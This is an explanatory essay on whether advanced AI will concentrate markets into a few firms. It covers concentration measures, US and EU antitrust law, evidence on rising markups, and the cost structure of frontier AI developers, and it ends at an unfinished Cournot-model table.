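# Will advanced AI concentrate markets into a few firms, and what could antitrust do about it?

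## How concentration is measured and what competition law forbids

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales or usage. Many economists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to increase it. A frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date) costs a lot to build but comparatively little to run for one more user. Data from users may help the leader stay ahead, and a company can copy AI labour far more cheaply than it can recruit and train people. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, is the main body of law governments use against firms that suppress competition. The oldest US antitrust statute dates from 1890.

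The expectation that AI will concentrate markets covers both the supply of AI, where a handful of companies may provide most of the models that everyone else uses, and the industries that use it, such as banking, retail and law. Either can become concentrated without the other. If a single developer sold the same model to every law firm at the same price, it might help small firms catch up with large ones, and legal services could stay unconcentrated even though one company supplied the AI. Alternatively, dozens of developers might compete fiercely while only the largest retailers had the records and engineers to make much use of their models. In that case, breaking up a developer would not help small retailers.

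### Why some markets end up with few firms

A fixed cost is one that stays the same however much a firm produces, and marginal cost is the cost of one more unit. Suppose a company spends $10 billion to develop a product and then $1 to supply each unit. If it sells 1 billion units, the fixed cost is $10 per unit and the average cost is $11. If it sells 10 billion, the fixed cost is $1 per unit and the average cost is $2. Economists call this fall in average cost as output grows economies of scale.

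A rival that wants to enter must spend its own $10 billion. If two firms split a demand of 10 billion units evenly, each spends $15 billion, or $30 billion together, where one firm would have spent $20 billion. A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can serve it at lower total cost than two or more firms could. How much this matters depends heavily on the second firm's entry cost. If a follower could reproduce the product for $1 billion instead of $10 billion, having two firms would raise total cost from $20 billion to $21 billion, and competition is probably worth the extra $1 billion.

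Fixed costs also make it harder to detect market power, a firm's ability to hold its price above the competitive level, or its quality below it, without losing too many customers. Economists often look for market power in the markup, which is the price divided by marginal cost, so a markup of 1.6 means a price 60% above marginal cost. But a company in the example that charged its marginal cost of $1 would never recover its $10 billion fixed cost. If it sold 10 billion units, it would have to charge $2 to break even, a markup of 2 with no profit. The long rise in average US markups since 1980 therefore doesn't by itself show that market power has grown.

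Network effects arise when a product's value to one user depends on how many others use it, so they work through demand, whereas scale economies work through costs. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) distinguish direct network effects, as when a messaging service becomes more useful because more of one's friends use it, from indirect ones, where users on one side of a platform attract users on the other, as phone owners attract app developers. Data feedback loops are similar, in that more users generate more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. Tipping occurs when one supplier's lead begins to reinforce itself in one of these ways and the market moves to that supplier, which becomes dominant.

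These conditions don't make tipping inevitable. If people can easily use two services at once or switch between them, a lead in users need not grow. A data feedback loop weakens if more queries add little to what a system has already learned. Still, the conditions are common in digital industries. In *Market Power, Competition and Innovation in digital markets*, a survey of the economics literature, Calvano and Polo (2019) attribute the frequent concentration of digital markets to network effects and the need for large amounts of data. In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (2026), Reiko Aoki, an economist at Japan's competition authority, finds network effects and economies of scale at every level of AI production, from data to models.

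### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

The standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. For three firms with shares of 50, 30 and 20, the HHI is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the firm with half the sales contributes about two-thirds of that total. The index ranges from close to zero for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a market with a single seller.

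The index is easier to understand when converted into a number of equal-sized firms. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of such firms that would produce the same score, so a score of 3,800 corresponds to about 2.6 firms. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) traces this interpretation to the economist Morris Adelman.

The two US federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), use the index to screen mergers. Their 2023 guidelines classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. A market of five equal firms is above that threshold, at 2,000, and a market of six is below it, at 1,667. According to the Department of Justice's *Applying the Merger Guidelines*, a merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares. If the firms with 30% and 20% in the example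 merged, the index would rise by 2 × 30 × 20 = 1,200, from 3,800 to 5,000.

The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or leaves the merged firm with over 30% of the market. The companies can rebut the presumption, but they need stronger evidence the further the merger exceeds the thresholds.

The agencies' threshold for a highly concentrated market was 1,800 from 1982 until 2010, when they raised it to 2,500. They returned it to 1,800 in the 2023 guidelines (Congressional Research Service, 2024). After the change of administration, the FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, refused calls to drop those guidelines, citing the need for stability (Vedder, *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines*). The thresholds apply only to mergers, so a firm that outsells its rivals breaks no rule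 even if the market reaches 3,800 as a result.

### Why a high score does not prove market power

A market of five equal firms has an index of 2,000. If one of them finds a cheaper way to make the product, cuts its price and grows to 40% of sales while the others shrink to 15% each, the index rises to 2,500, even though customers pay less than before. Economists once tended to infer market power directly from concentration, and Akimitsu cites a warning by Steven Berry and colleagues against doing so again. According to Akimitsu, Carl Shapiro argues that what matters is why concentration rose, which one can judge only market by market.

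The result also depends on where one draws the market's boundaries. If ten towns of equal size each have a single independent grocer, the national index is 1,000, which looks competitive, but each town is a monopoly with a local index of 10,000. If a chain then opens a shop in every town and takes half the trade, the national index rises to 2,750 and every local one falls to 5,000. Someone with only the national figures would conclude that competition had got worse, even though every shopper can now choose between two shops.

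Something like this seems to have happened in the United States. Akimitsu reports that Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found that national concentration rose between 1990 and 2014 while local concentration fell. Benkard and colleagues, who drew product markets as narrowly as an antitrust court would, found that the median index fell between 1994 and 2019.

Competition lawyers define a market as the products that buyers would regard as substitutes for one another. This is hard to settle for AI. A company might have 60% of the sales of AI coding tools but a small fraction of the sales of all business software, and lawyers on the two sides of a case would define the market differently. Products also change quickly, so last year's shares may be a poor guide to who can raise prices next year. Aoki therefore proposes a dashboard that measures market power, ease of entry, innovation, switching and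 access to strategic inputs, with weights that differ across technologies and over time. That seems sensible, but it leaves a good deal to the judgment of whoever sets the weights. One attraction of the HHI is that two people with the same sales figures and the same market boundary will get the same answer.

### US law: monopoly and monopolization

Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890 and added the Clayton Act and the Federal Trade Commission Act in 1914. Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids, as illegal whatever the justification. According to the FTC, such agreements can be crimes, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual.

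Section 2 deals with single firms and prohibits monopolization, which means gaining or keeping a monopoly by exclusionary conduct. According to the FTC, a firm may lawfully hold a monopoly, charge high prices, or try to win a monopoly by methods that some people might find aggressive.

Courts first decide whether a firm has monopoly power, the long-term ability to raise prices or exclude competitors. The FTC notes that courts typically do not find monopoly power if the firm has less than 50% of sales, that some have required a much higher share, and that the position must be one that new entrants could not soon erode. Courts then examine how the firm got or kept its position. The firm has a good defense if it did so through a better product, superior management or historical accident.

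The Microsoft case, which the government brought in 1998, shows what competition law forbids. Microsoft had a monopoly in operating systems for personal computers. It included its own browser, Internet Explorer, with every copy of Windows sold to computer makers and made rival browsers technically difficult to use. It also offered free licences and rebates that discouraged software developers from promoting or building on other browsers. Rivals could still reach customers, but the court found that Microsoft had cut off the cheapest ways of doing so. Using control of a route to customers, as Microsoft did, or of an input to shut out or weaken rivals is called foreclosure. A firm that controlled an input, such as a scarce chip, could do it by refusing to supply competitors or by supplying them on worse terms.

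If the company with the $10 billion fixed cost serves the whole market because no one else can match its average cost of $2, it is a lawful monopolist, and Section 2 does not stop it from charging $5. The section applies once the company does something like paying distributors to refuse rival products. So the law against monopolization can do very little if AI concentrates markets purely through economies of scale, but much more if the leading firms use their position to block challengers.

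Merger control can stop a deal before it harms competition. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly", so the government need not wait for the harm to happen. The U.S. Code's *Acquisition by one corporation of stock of another* (2024) applies the ban to the purchase of "any part" of a company's stock, so a minority stake can be covered. Companies must notify the agencies of large deals in advance. For 2026 the FTC set the minimum size at $133.9 million, subject to exemptions, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026). These rules don't apply when a firm grows by building a better model and selling more of it, because it makes no acquisition.

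### EU law: abuse of dominance and duties in advance

The European rules are organized similarly. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers anticompetitive agreements, Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, and a separate regulation governs mergers. Dominance is again lawful in itself. The European Commission, which enforces these rules alongside national authorities, considers dominance generally unlikely below a market share of 40%. According to the law firm White & Case's summary of the Commission's 2026 guidelines, a firm with a smaller share can still be dominant if customers generally depend on it or if its competitors face serious limits on capacity. The capacity exception could matter in AI, where a rival with a good model may lack the computing power to serve more users.

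European courts hold that a dominant firm has a special responsibility not to distort competition. The European Commission adopted its first full guidelines on exclusionary abuses on 3 September 2026, replacing its enforcement priorities from 2009. The practices they cover include selling at a loss to drive out rivals, tying one product to another, refusing to supply, and favouring one's own products over those of competitors on the same platform. A dominant firm can defend its conduct by showing that it was objectively necessary or produced efficiencies that benefit consumers.

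Europe and the United States treat high prices differently. The European Commission's 2013 factsheet *Antitrust procedures in abuse of dominance* lists excessive prices among the possible abuses, so the lawful monopolist charging $5 would face somewhat more legal risk in the European Union than in the United States. Fines can reach 10% of a company's annual turnover.

In April 2026 the European Commission published draft merger guidelines organised around market power, and it planned to finish them by the end of the year. The draft would class a market share as "high" from 40% and "very high" from 50%, according to Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*.

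Enforcement under Article 102 and Section 2 is slow. An authority has to define a market, prove dominance, establish what the firm did and then defend its decision on appeal, and the market can tip in the meantime. The European Union (2022) adopted the Digital Markets Act partly for this reason. According to its fifth recital, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, enforcement under Articles 101 and 102 comes after the event and requires an extensive investigation of complex facts in every case. The Act imposes duties on gatekeepers, which are large platforms designated by the Commission, including Google and Meta. These duties apply without the Commission having to prove an abuse first. Articles 101 and 102 still apply to the same companies.

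### Structural and behavioural remedies

A court or authority that finds a violation can impose a structural or a behavioural remedy. A structural remedy breaks up the firm, for instance by making it sell a business, while a behavioural remedy leaves the firm whole but orders it to change its conduct. The Microsoft case ended with a behavioural remedy, a settlement in which the company agreed to stop certain practices that were holding back rival browsers.

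Much of the caution about break-ups comes from fixed costs. If the company that sells 10 billion units were split into two equal competitors, each would have to fund the next $10 billion product from half the sales, and average cost would rise from $2 to $3. Competition might still leave customers better off if the monopolist had been charging $5, but not if it had been charging $2.50. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp argues in the *Yale Law Journal* that breaking up firms with extensive economies of scale and scope will harm consumers and most suppliers, including workers.

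That objection is weaker against a vertical split, which separates a firm's input business from the business that competes for final customers. Each part can keep its scale, and the owner of the input no longer has a competing product to favour. The firm does lose any savings from running the two together. A behavioural order avoids that loss, but the firm keeps its reason to exclude rivals, and someone has to monitor its compliance for years.

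Hovenkamp would often prefer to change how a platform makes decisions without breaking up its assets, or to require it to pool valuable information or interoperate with competitors. An interoperability mandate is a legal duty to let rivals' products connect to a firm's system on stated terms. If users of a small messaging service can write to users of the large one, people can join the small service without their friends switching too, and the leader no longer has the benefits of a large network to itself. The mandate does not lower the fixed cost of entry, though, so a rival still has to raise the $10 billion needed to build its product.

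## Superstar firms and rising markups since 1980

Two 2020 papers in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* are among the best-known evidence that US business was shifting towards a few large firms well before generative AI came into wide use. One used data up to 2012 to study how industries divide their sales and income, and the other used data up to 2016 to study prices relative to costs. Other economists have since challenged both papers. The debate matters for AI because one of the main explanations for the shift is software, which, like an AI model, costs a lot to build and little to copy.

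### Sales moved to firms with low labour shares

Labour's share of income, the part that workers receive as pay, has fallen in the United States and many other countries. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) attribute this fall to superstar firms, which are highly productive and take a large share of their industry's sales with relatively little labour.

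Suppose an industry has two firms. One pays its workers 70% of its value added (roughly, its sales minus what it spends on materials), and the other pays 50%. If the firms are the same size, labour's share for the whole industry is 60%. If the second firm grows until it has 80% of the industry, labour's share falls to 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54%, even though neither firm has changed the share it pays its workers.

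To see whether something like this had happened, they used the US Economic Census, a compulsory survey the government conducts every five years. Their data cover 676 industries in six sectors, which account for about 80% of US employment and output, from 1982 to 2012 (from 1992 for finance and for utilities and transport). They measured concentration by the sales shares of the four largest and 20 largest firms in each industry, and by the HHI. All three measures rose on average. In retail, the top four firms' share of a typical industry rose by about 2.3 percentage points every five years, or 14 points over the three decades. In manufacturing, it rose by about 6 points. Employment concentration rose more slowly than sales concentration, which suggests that the leading firms' sales grew faster than their workforces.

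Labour's share fell most in the industries that concentrated most. In manufacturing, an extra 10-point gain for the top four firms over five years went with an extra fall of about 1.5 points in payroll's share of value added. That is only a correlation, and it could arise if every firm in a concentrating industry had squeezed its workers. So they split labour's share into two parts:

labour's share = unweighted average across firms + Σ (firm's share of industry − average share) × (firm's labour share − average labour share)

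In the two-firm example, the unweighted average stays at 60% as the second firm grows, while the second part falls from zero to −6 points. The paper also adds terms for firms that open or close.

In manufacturing, payroll's share of value added fell by 16.1 points between 1982 and 2012. The decline at the average surviving firm accounted for 2.9 points of this, and the movement of business between surviving firms accounted for 13.2. Closures lowered the share by about 5 points, and new firms raised it by the same amount. If benefits such as health insurance are counted as pay, the share fell by 18.5 points, and the decline at the average surviving firm accounted for only 0.2.

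The results outside manufacturing are less striking. The census doesn't record value added there, so the measure is payroll as a share of sales. That ratio fell by 0.9 percentage points in retail over thirty years and by 1.8 points in utilities and transport over twenty. It barely moved in wholesale and services, and it rose by 3.3 points in finance. The national accounts show a clearer decline, but in the census data the large fall is mostly in manufacturing. In all six sectors, however, the reallocation pushed labour's share down. In the five sectors outside manufacturing, the average surviving firm's labour share rose.

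In a model by Autor and colleagues, tougher competition can raise concentration and the average markup while lowering labour's share. A firm's labour share equals its output elasticity of labour (the percentage by which output grows when the firm uses 1% more labour) divided by its markup. If an industry has two firms, both with an elasticity of 0.7, the one with a 70% labour share has a markup of 1 and the one with a 50% share has a markup of 1.4. When the second firm grows from half the industry to 80%, the average markup rises from 1.2 to 1.32, even though neither firm has raised its own. Such a shift can happen when buyers become better at comparing prices. Every firm has to accept a slimmer markup, but the most efficient firms also take business from less efficient ones, which raises concentration. If the efficient firms are far enough ahead, this shift outweighs the slimmer markups,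 so the average markup rises and labour's share falls.

### Estimating markups from company accounts

*The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimates markups for individual firms. Company accounts don't report marginal cost, so the paper infers it from the way each firm uses its inputs, a method that the economist Robert Hall introduced in the 1980s.

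Take a firm that spends $70 on variable inputs, such as materials and production workers, for every $100 of sales. Assume its output elasticity is 0.85, so that 1% more inputs yields 0.85% more output. Buying 1% more inputs costs the firm $0.70 and gives it extra output worth $0.85 at its current price. Price is therefore 0.85 / 0.70 = 1.21 times marginal cost. In general:

markup = output elasticity of a variable input ÷ that input's share of revenue

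If the firm later needs only $53 of inputs for every $100 of sales and the elasticity is still 0.85, its markup is 0.85 / 0.53 = 1.60. The formula assumes that the firm minimises its costs, can adjust the input freely within the year and can't influence the input's price. It requires no knowledge of customers or competitors, so economists can apply it to thousands of firms in different industries.

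De Loecker and colleagues applied it to Compustat, a database of the accounts of publicly traded companies. These companies employed 29% of US private-sector workers in 2000. They used "cost of goods sold", an accounting item covering materials, production labour and energy, as the variable input. They estimated the elasticities separately for each broad sector and year, and found much the same pattern when they fixed the elasticity at 0.85 throughout.

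The average markup, weighted by sales, fell from 1.34 at its peak in the 1960s to 1.21 in 1980, then rose to 1.61 by 2016. On average, prices went from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61% above in 2016. The median markup stayed flat, while the markup at the 90th percentile rose from 1.5 to 2.5. About two-thirds of the increase in the average came from sales moving to firms with high markups, and the rest came from firms raising their own markups.

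A high markup may only cover fixed costs, so "The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications" also estimates profits after deducting overhead and capital. It finds that the average profit rate rose from about 1% of sales in 1980 to 8% in 2016. Overhead also rose, from 15% to 21% of total cost, but not enough to account for the whole increase in markups, so the paper concludes that market power grew.

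I think the more interesting implication of these figures concerns fixed costs.

Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups*, give a formula linking markups to profits. The ratio of average cost to marginal cost equals the markup multiplied by one minus the profit share of revenue. With a markup of 1.21 and profits of 1%, average cost is 1.20 times marginal cost. With a markup of 1.61 and profits of 8%, it is 1.48 times. These figures are rough because the formula is exact only for a single firm. If average cost had stayed at 1.20 times marginal cost, a markup of 1.61 would have meant profits of about 25% of sales. Most of the extra markup therefore seems to have covered costs that don't vary with output.

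Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, asked at the Kansas City Fed's *Panel on Changing Market Structure and Implications for Monetary Policy* why inflation was so low if markups had risen so much. One possible explanation is that marginal costs fell faster than average costs, which would let markups rise without faster price increases. Syverson thought this could work in principle but doubted that the effect was large enough.

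### Which costs are variable, and whether technology changed

The estimates depend heavily on treating the cost of goods sold as the variable input. De Loecker and colleagues classify selling, general and administrative expenses as overhead. These include advertising, rent, executive pay and sales salaries, and some surely grow when a firm sells more.

Suppose a firm spends $70 of every $100 in sales on goods sold and $15 on selling and administration. Some years later it spends $53 and $32, because it has cut production staff and hired more salespeople. A markup calculated from the cost of goods sold alone rises from 1.21 to 1.60. But the two kinds of spending total 85% of revenue in both years, so if both are variable, the markup hasn't changed unless the elasticity has. James Traina raised this objection in 2018. Fernald and colleagues, one of whom is Traina, list his estimates among several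 that show no dramatic increase. Overhead actually grew less than in this example, so counting it as variable doesn't necessarily remove the whole rise in markups.

The elasticity is a second weak point. Fernald and colleagues describe the markup as a residual because it absorbs any error in the estimated elasticity. If a firm automates and its true elasticity for variable inputs drops from 0.85 to 0.65, a revenue share of 53% implies a markup of 1.23, barely above its starting level. De Loecker and Eeckhout, in *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, argue that markups rose mainly because sales moved between firms and variable inputs took a smaller share of revenue, and that elasticities did not rise. But the original estimates used the same elasticity for every firm in a broad sector in a given year. If the largest firms in a sector had automated more than the others, the method would have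 counted some of that difference as a higher markup.

Estimates from other data are generally lower. According to Fernald and colleagues, most studies that apply Hall's original method to whole industries find markups of only 3% to 6%, and an update with data through 2016 also finds modest markups. Akimitsu cites Syverson's more general warning that markups estimated from company accounts rest on strong assumptions.

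### The companies missing from the sample

Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment also titled *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, reran De Loecker and colleagues' method on the data that the 2020 article describes. They found that the original code had dropped every observation with no figure for capital or for selling, general and administrative expenses. The article didn't mention either restriction, and together they removed 27% of the observations.

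US accounting rules don't require companies to report selling and administrative expenses as a separate item, and some large companies, including Ford, Delta Airlines and UPS, haven't done so consistently. Observations without this item tended to have lower sales and higher costs of goods sold, and the gap widened over time. Excluding these observations therefore made the rise in markups look steeper.

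With these observations restored, the average markup rises gradually until 2008 and then jumps, ending near the original 2016 level. Nearly all of the increase comes from finance and insurance, and much of that comes from an accounting quirk. Compustat counts the interest a lender receives as sales but usually doesn't count the interest it pays as part of the cost of goods sold. The method puts the markup of Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, at 267% in 2011 and 2,130% in 2016, which can't be a sensible measure of its pricing power. Without finance and insurance, the average markup rises from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 in 2016.

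De Loecker and colleagues replied in October 2025 that outliers in pharmaceuticals had produced the new results. They say in their abstract, reproduced on the Japanese economics blog himaginary (2025), that small firms with real costs but negligible sales had distorted the elasticities for a whole sector. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu then removed the pharmaceutical industry, and the results hardly changed. They argue that De Loecker and colleagues had dropped only the drug firms with low markups and kept those with very high ones.

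This answer is fairly convincing. A broad rise in markups should still appear when one narrow industry is removed, and it should not depend on leaving out Ford. But in the full data, sales still moved towards firms with high markups, and the highest markups still rose further above the rest, though the increase in the upper tenth was about half as large. The big change is within firms. Outside finance, the average firm's own markup fell over time, whereas De Loecker and colleagues had found that it rose. That looks much more like Autor and colleagues' model, in which efficient firms grow under tougher competition, than like an economy where firms in general gained power over their customers.

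Even the modest increase depends on how the average weights firms. Weighting by sales gives high-markup firms more influence than weighting by costs, because their sales are high relative to their input costs. When Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu weighted firms by input costs, they found little or no change in the average markup.

### National industries and the products people choose between

Separately, the evidence on concentration is weakened because census industries often don't correspond to markets. Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang (2023), in *Concentration in Product Markets*, give the example of drinks containers. A soda company can choose between cans and bottles but can't use paint cans, yet the census puts all metal cans in one industry and glass and plastic bottles in two others. Even one of the most detailed census categories includes mouthwash, sunscreen and hair dye.

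They used a survey that asks about 25,000 Americans a year which brands they buy. It let them measure concentration in several hundred narrow markets for consumer goods and services, from chewing gum to car insurance. They matched each brand to the company that owned it and included imports, which the census leaves out. The median HHI fell from 2,362 in 1994 to 2,045 in 2019, equivalent to going from 4.2 equal-sized firms to 4.9. The share of markets with an HHI above 2,500 fell from 47% to 39%.

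These narrow markets are much more concentrated than the census suggests, even though their concentration has been falling. In Autor and colleagues' data, the average HHI in a sector ranged from about 85 in services in 1987 to 950 in manufacturing in 2007, low enough to give a merger authority little reason to worry. When Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang combined their narrow markets into broad sectors, concentration rose over time, as it does in the census. Both findings can be right, because a few companies may have come to sell a larger share of supermarket goods overall while facing more competitors for each item.

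A 2021 abstract of the paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Concentration in product markets* (2021), suggests this might happen because efficient firms enter one another's home markets as it becomes cheaper to supply neighbouring products or regions. The 2023 version finds little sign that firms expanded into new regions, so they more likely enter through new products. This seems to conflict with Autor and colleagues' finding that the largest firm in an industry was active in 13 other industries in 1982 and fewer than nine in 2012. Firms may have added products close to their main business while dropping unrelated ones, but neither paper tests this directly.

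Retail may be an exception to the fall in local concentration that Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found. Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang cite Smith and Ocampo's finding that retail concentration rose both locally and nationally up to 2012.

The survey has gaps too, because it relies on people's memory of what they bought and mostly leaves out goods that businesses sell to each other. A fall in concentration among consumer brands is therefore weak evidence about AI markets, where businesses buy the chips and cloud computing and account for much of the demand for models.

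### Weak enforcement, globalisation or software

Some economists think American markets became less competitive because antitrust enforcement weakened. According to Akimitsu, Thomas Philippon makes this argument by comparing them with European markets. Autor and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from Europe, because concentration and labour's share followed similar trends there even though European authorities had acted more aggressively against large firms. They also found that productivity and innovation grew faster in the US industries that were concentrating, which would be surprising if the main cause were incumbents sheltered from competition. But Akimitsu cites work by Grullon and co-authors that found higher margins and no efficiency gains in concentrating industries, so this point is not settled.

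A shift of sales towards high-markup firms may still reflect weak antitrust enforcement. When one company buys another, the buyer's sales go up, and this appears in the data as reallocation even if the government should have blocked the merger. Autor and colleagues checked for this by repeating their analysis on individual shops and factories, which continue to exist when their owner changes. The results were similar, so mergers probably don't explain most of the shift, though they may matter a great deal in particular industries such as hospitals.

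Nathan Miller, who co-wrote the comment on markups, reviewed studies that follow individual industries over several decades in *Rising Market Power*, published in Network Law Review. He concluded that most of the change came from technology. The competition economists Baker and Scott Morton dispute that reading in ProMarket, arguing that many studies with different methods and weaknesses all point to growing market power. That is a reasonable way to weigh imperfect evidence, but the argument is weaker now that the most famous of those studies looks so fragile.

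Globalisation could favour superstar firms by giving the most efficient producers a larger market, but it doesn't explain labour's falling share well. Autor and colleagues found that manufacturing industries more exposed to foreign competition lost jobs, but their labour share didn't fall more than it did in other industries. Concentration also rose in retail and wholesale, where imports compete much less directly with US firms.

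The remaining explanation is intangible capital, or assets without physical form, such as software, databases and designs. Suppose a retailer can spend $100 million on a stock-control system that saves $1 on every item it sells. A chain that sells 1 billion items a year pays 10 cents per item in the first year and comes out 90 cents ahead. A chain that sells 50 million pays $2 per item and is better off without the system. The large chain now has lower marginal costs, so it can cut its prices, take customers from the small one and still have a higher markup than before. Autor and colleagues cite James Bessen's example of Walmart, which invested heavily in technology to track its supplies and inventory on a scale that smaller competitors arguably couldn't match. They also cite several groups, including Philippe Aghion and co-authors, who have developed versions of the argument.

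This explanation fits more of the evidence than the other two. It can account for leading firms' sales growing faster than their staff, productivity growth in concentrating industries, and the widening gap between average and marginal costs. Autor and colleagues also found that the link between concentration and a falling labour share was almost twice as strong in high-tech industries. None of this proves that software was the cause. De Loecker and colleagues take no position on causes in their main paper, but they report in a companion study that both technology and changes in market structure contributed.

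Of the three explanations, intangible capital applies most directly to AI, because frontier models have the same mix of high fixed and low marginal costs. Globalisation applies in part, since a developer can sell the same model in many countries and spread the cost of training across them. Weak enforcement would worsen concentration in any industry, so it gives no particular reason to expect AI to concentrate markets.

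AI is less like earlier software for the businesses that use it. Walmart built systems that a small shop couldn't simply buy, but a small shop can rent an AI model and pay according to use. This turns a fixed cost into a variable one and removes much of the large chain's advantage. The advantage returns if a firm has to spend heavily on organising its records and redesigning its work before the model is useful.

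## The market for frontier AI models

Businesses that rent an AI model avoid most of the fixed cost of building one, which the developer has to pay. If fixed costs concentrate any part of the AI economy, it will most likely be the market for frontier models, where a developer may spend billions of dollars before it sells anything.

In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that high training costs and scarce talent, data and computing power pushed the market towards natural monopoly. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that businesses adapt to particular tasks.) OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, then had a clear technical lead with GPT-4. By the time they published a revised version, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard.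 Korinek and Vipra now described competition as fierce but still saw strong reasons why the market might concentrate later.

### Economies of scale and scope

Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into three kinds. Training the general model is a large fixed cost. Adapting it to a particular use, such as answering medical questions, is a smaller fixed cost. Running it for customers, or inference, is a variable cost. The large training cost gives developers economies of scale. Developers also have economies of scope, because the same model can check computer code, edit text and plan a holiday, so they can serve many industries without training a separate model for each.

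Compute, the computing power used to train and run models, is the most expensive input. Researchers have found regular relationships, called "scaling laws", between the compute that goes into a model and its performance, so developers can predict roughly what they will get for their money. According to Korinek and Vipra, the compute in leading models grew about fourfold a year over 15 years, while spending on it grew only about threefold a year because chips became cheaper. They cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the compute for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. If spending kept growing at the same rate, the equivalent figure for 2026 would be about $3.8 billion. The full cost would probably be higher, because such estimates usually leave out the trial runs that precede the final training run.

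The need for training data may favour companies that already own large online platforms. Developers were close to running out of good public text in 2024, and 79% of US news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-gathering software. Google and Meta can train on material from their own services. A developer without such a service can generate synthetic data with another model, but the compute this takes raises its fixed costs.

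Skilled researchers are also scarce, and they prefer to work where they will have plenty of compute and talented colleagues. A new entrant therefore often has to pay more to hire them away from the leading firms.

Network effects are much weaker for AI models than for social networks, since someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when a friend joins. A data feedback loop exists, but Korinek and Vipra say that user data is not the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if the value of extra data falls quickly enough. Their case for concentration therefore rests mostly on costs and the possibility that the leading firm's AI will speed up that firm's research.

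### What one developer spends and earns

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published detailed accounts when it filed to go public in October 2026. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

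Anthropic lost more than $8 billion on its operations in 2025, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). It had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It also took about $2 billion in non-cash charges in the third quarter for matching employees' charitable donations.

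Most of the improvement since 2025 came from lower compute spending relative to revenue. Early that year Anthropic earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure, and by the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08. The figure fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, when this spending reached $9.9 billion, according to the research firm Sacra. The spending covers training and research as well as serving customers, so these figures don't separate fixed from variable costs.

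An anonymous compilation, *Private Company Research Note*, lists separate leaked figures for Anthropic's training spending in 2025, $4.1 billion, and its gross margin, 40%. The source is weak, but the figures allow a rough calculation. If the margin applies to 2025, Anthropic spent about $2.8 billion serving customers, on sales of $4.6 billion. Adding training brings the total to $6.9 billion, or $1.49 per dollar of sales. With ten times the sales and the same margin and training budget, the cost would fall to 69 cents per dollar of sales. Another tenfold increase in sales would only reduce it to 61 cents.

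Running a model costs far more than copying ordinary software, and a developer gets most of the benefit of scale before it becomes enormous. If several developers each sell tens of billions of dollars' worth of AI a year, the largest may have only a small cost advantage from spreading the same training cost over more sales.

The largest developers may be able to buy compute more cheaply. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to compute bought on short contracts, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals. Few companies could match Anthropic's spending commitments of $895.4 billion, which are mostly for compute and infrastructure and equal about 13 years of its revenue at the third-quarter rate.

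Reaching the frontier has cost much less than staying there. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used up only about $10 billion of investors' money. Customers' payments covered much of its spending.

### How many developers a market can support

The nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot devised a model that economists still use to relate fixed costs to the number of firms. In the model, firms sell identical products, and each decides how much to produce. The price falls as their total output, *Q*, rises, and with linear demand it is *a − bQ*. Suppose every firm has marginal cost *c* and fixed cost *F*.

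If there are *n* firms, each does best by producing (*a − c*) / *b*(*n* + 1), given what the others produce. The price is then (*a − c*) / (*n* + 1) above marginal cost. Multiplying the two gives each firm's earnings before its fixed cost:

earnings per firm = *S* / (*n* + 1)², where *S* = (*a − c*)² / *b*

*S* measures the size of the market. If anyone can enter, new firms keep arriving until these earnings only just cover the fixed cost, so that:

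*n* + 1 = √(*S* / *F*)

The table shows the result for a market of size 400, with *a − c* = 20 and *b* = 1.

| Fixed cost | Number of firms | Output per firm | Price above marginal cost | Earnings per firm before fixed cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
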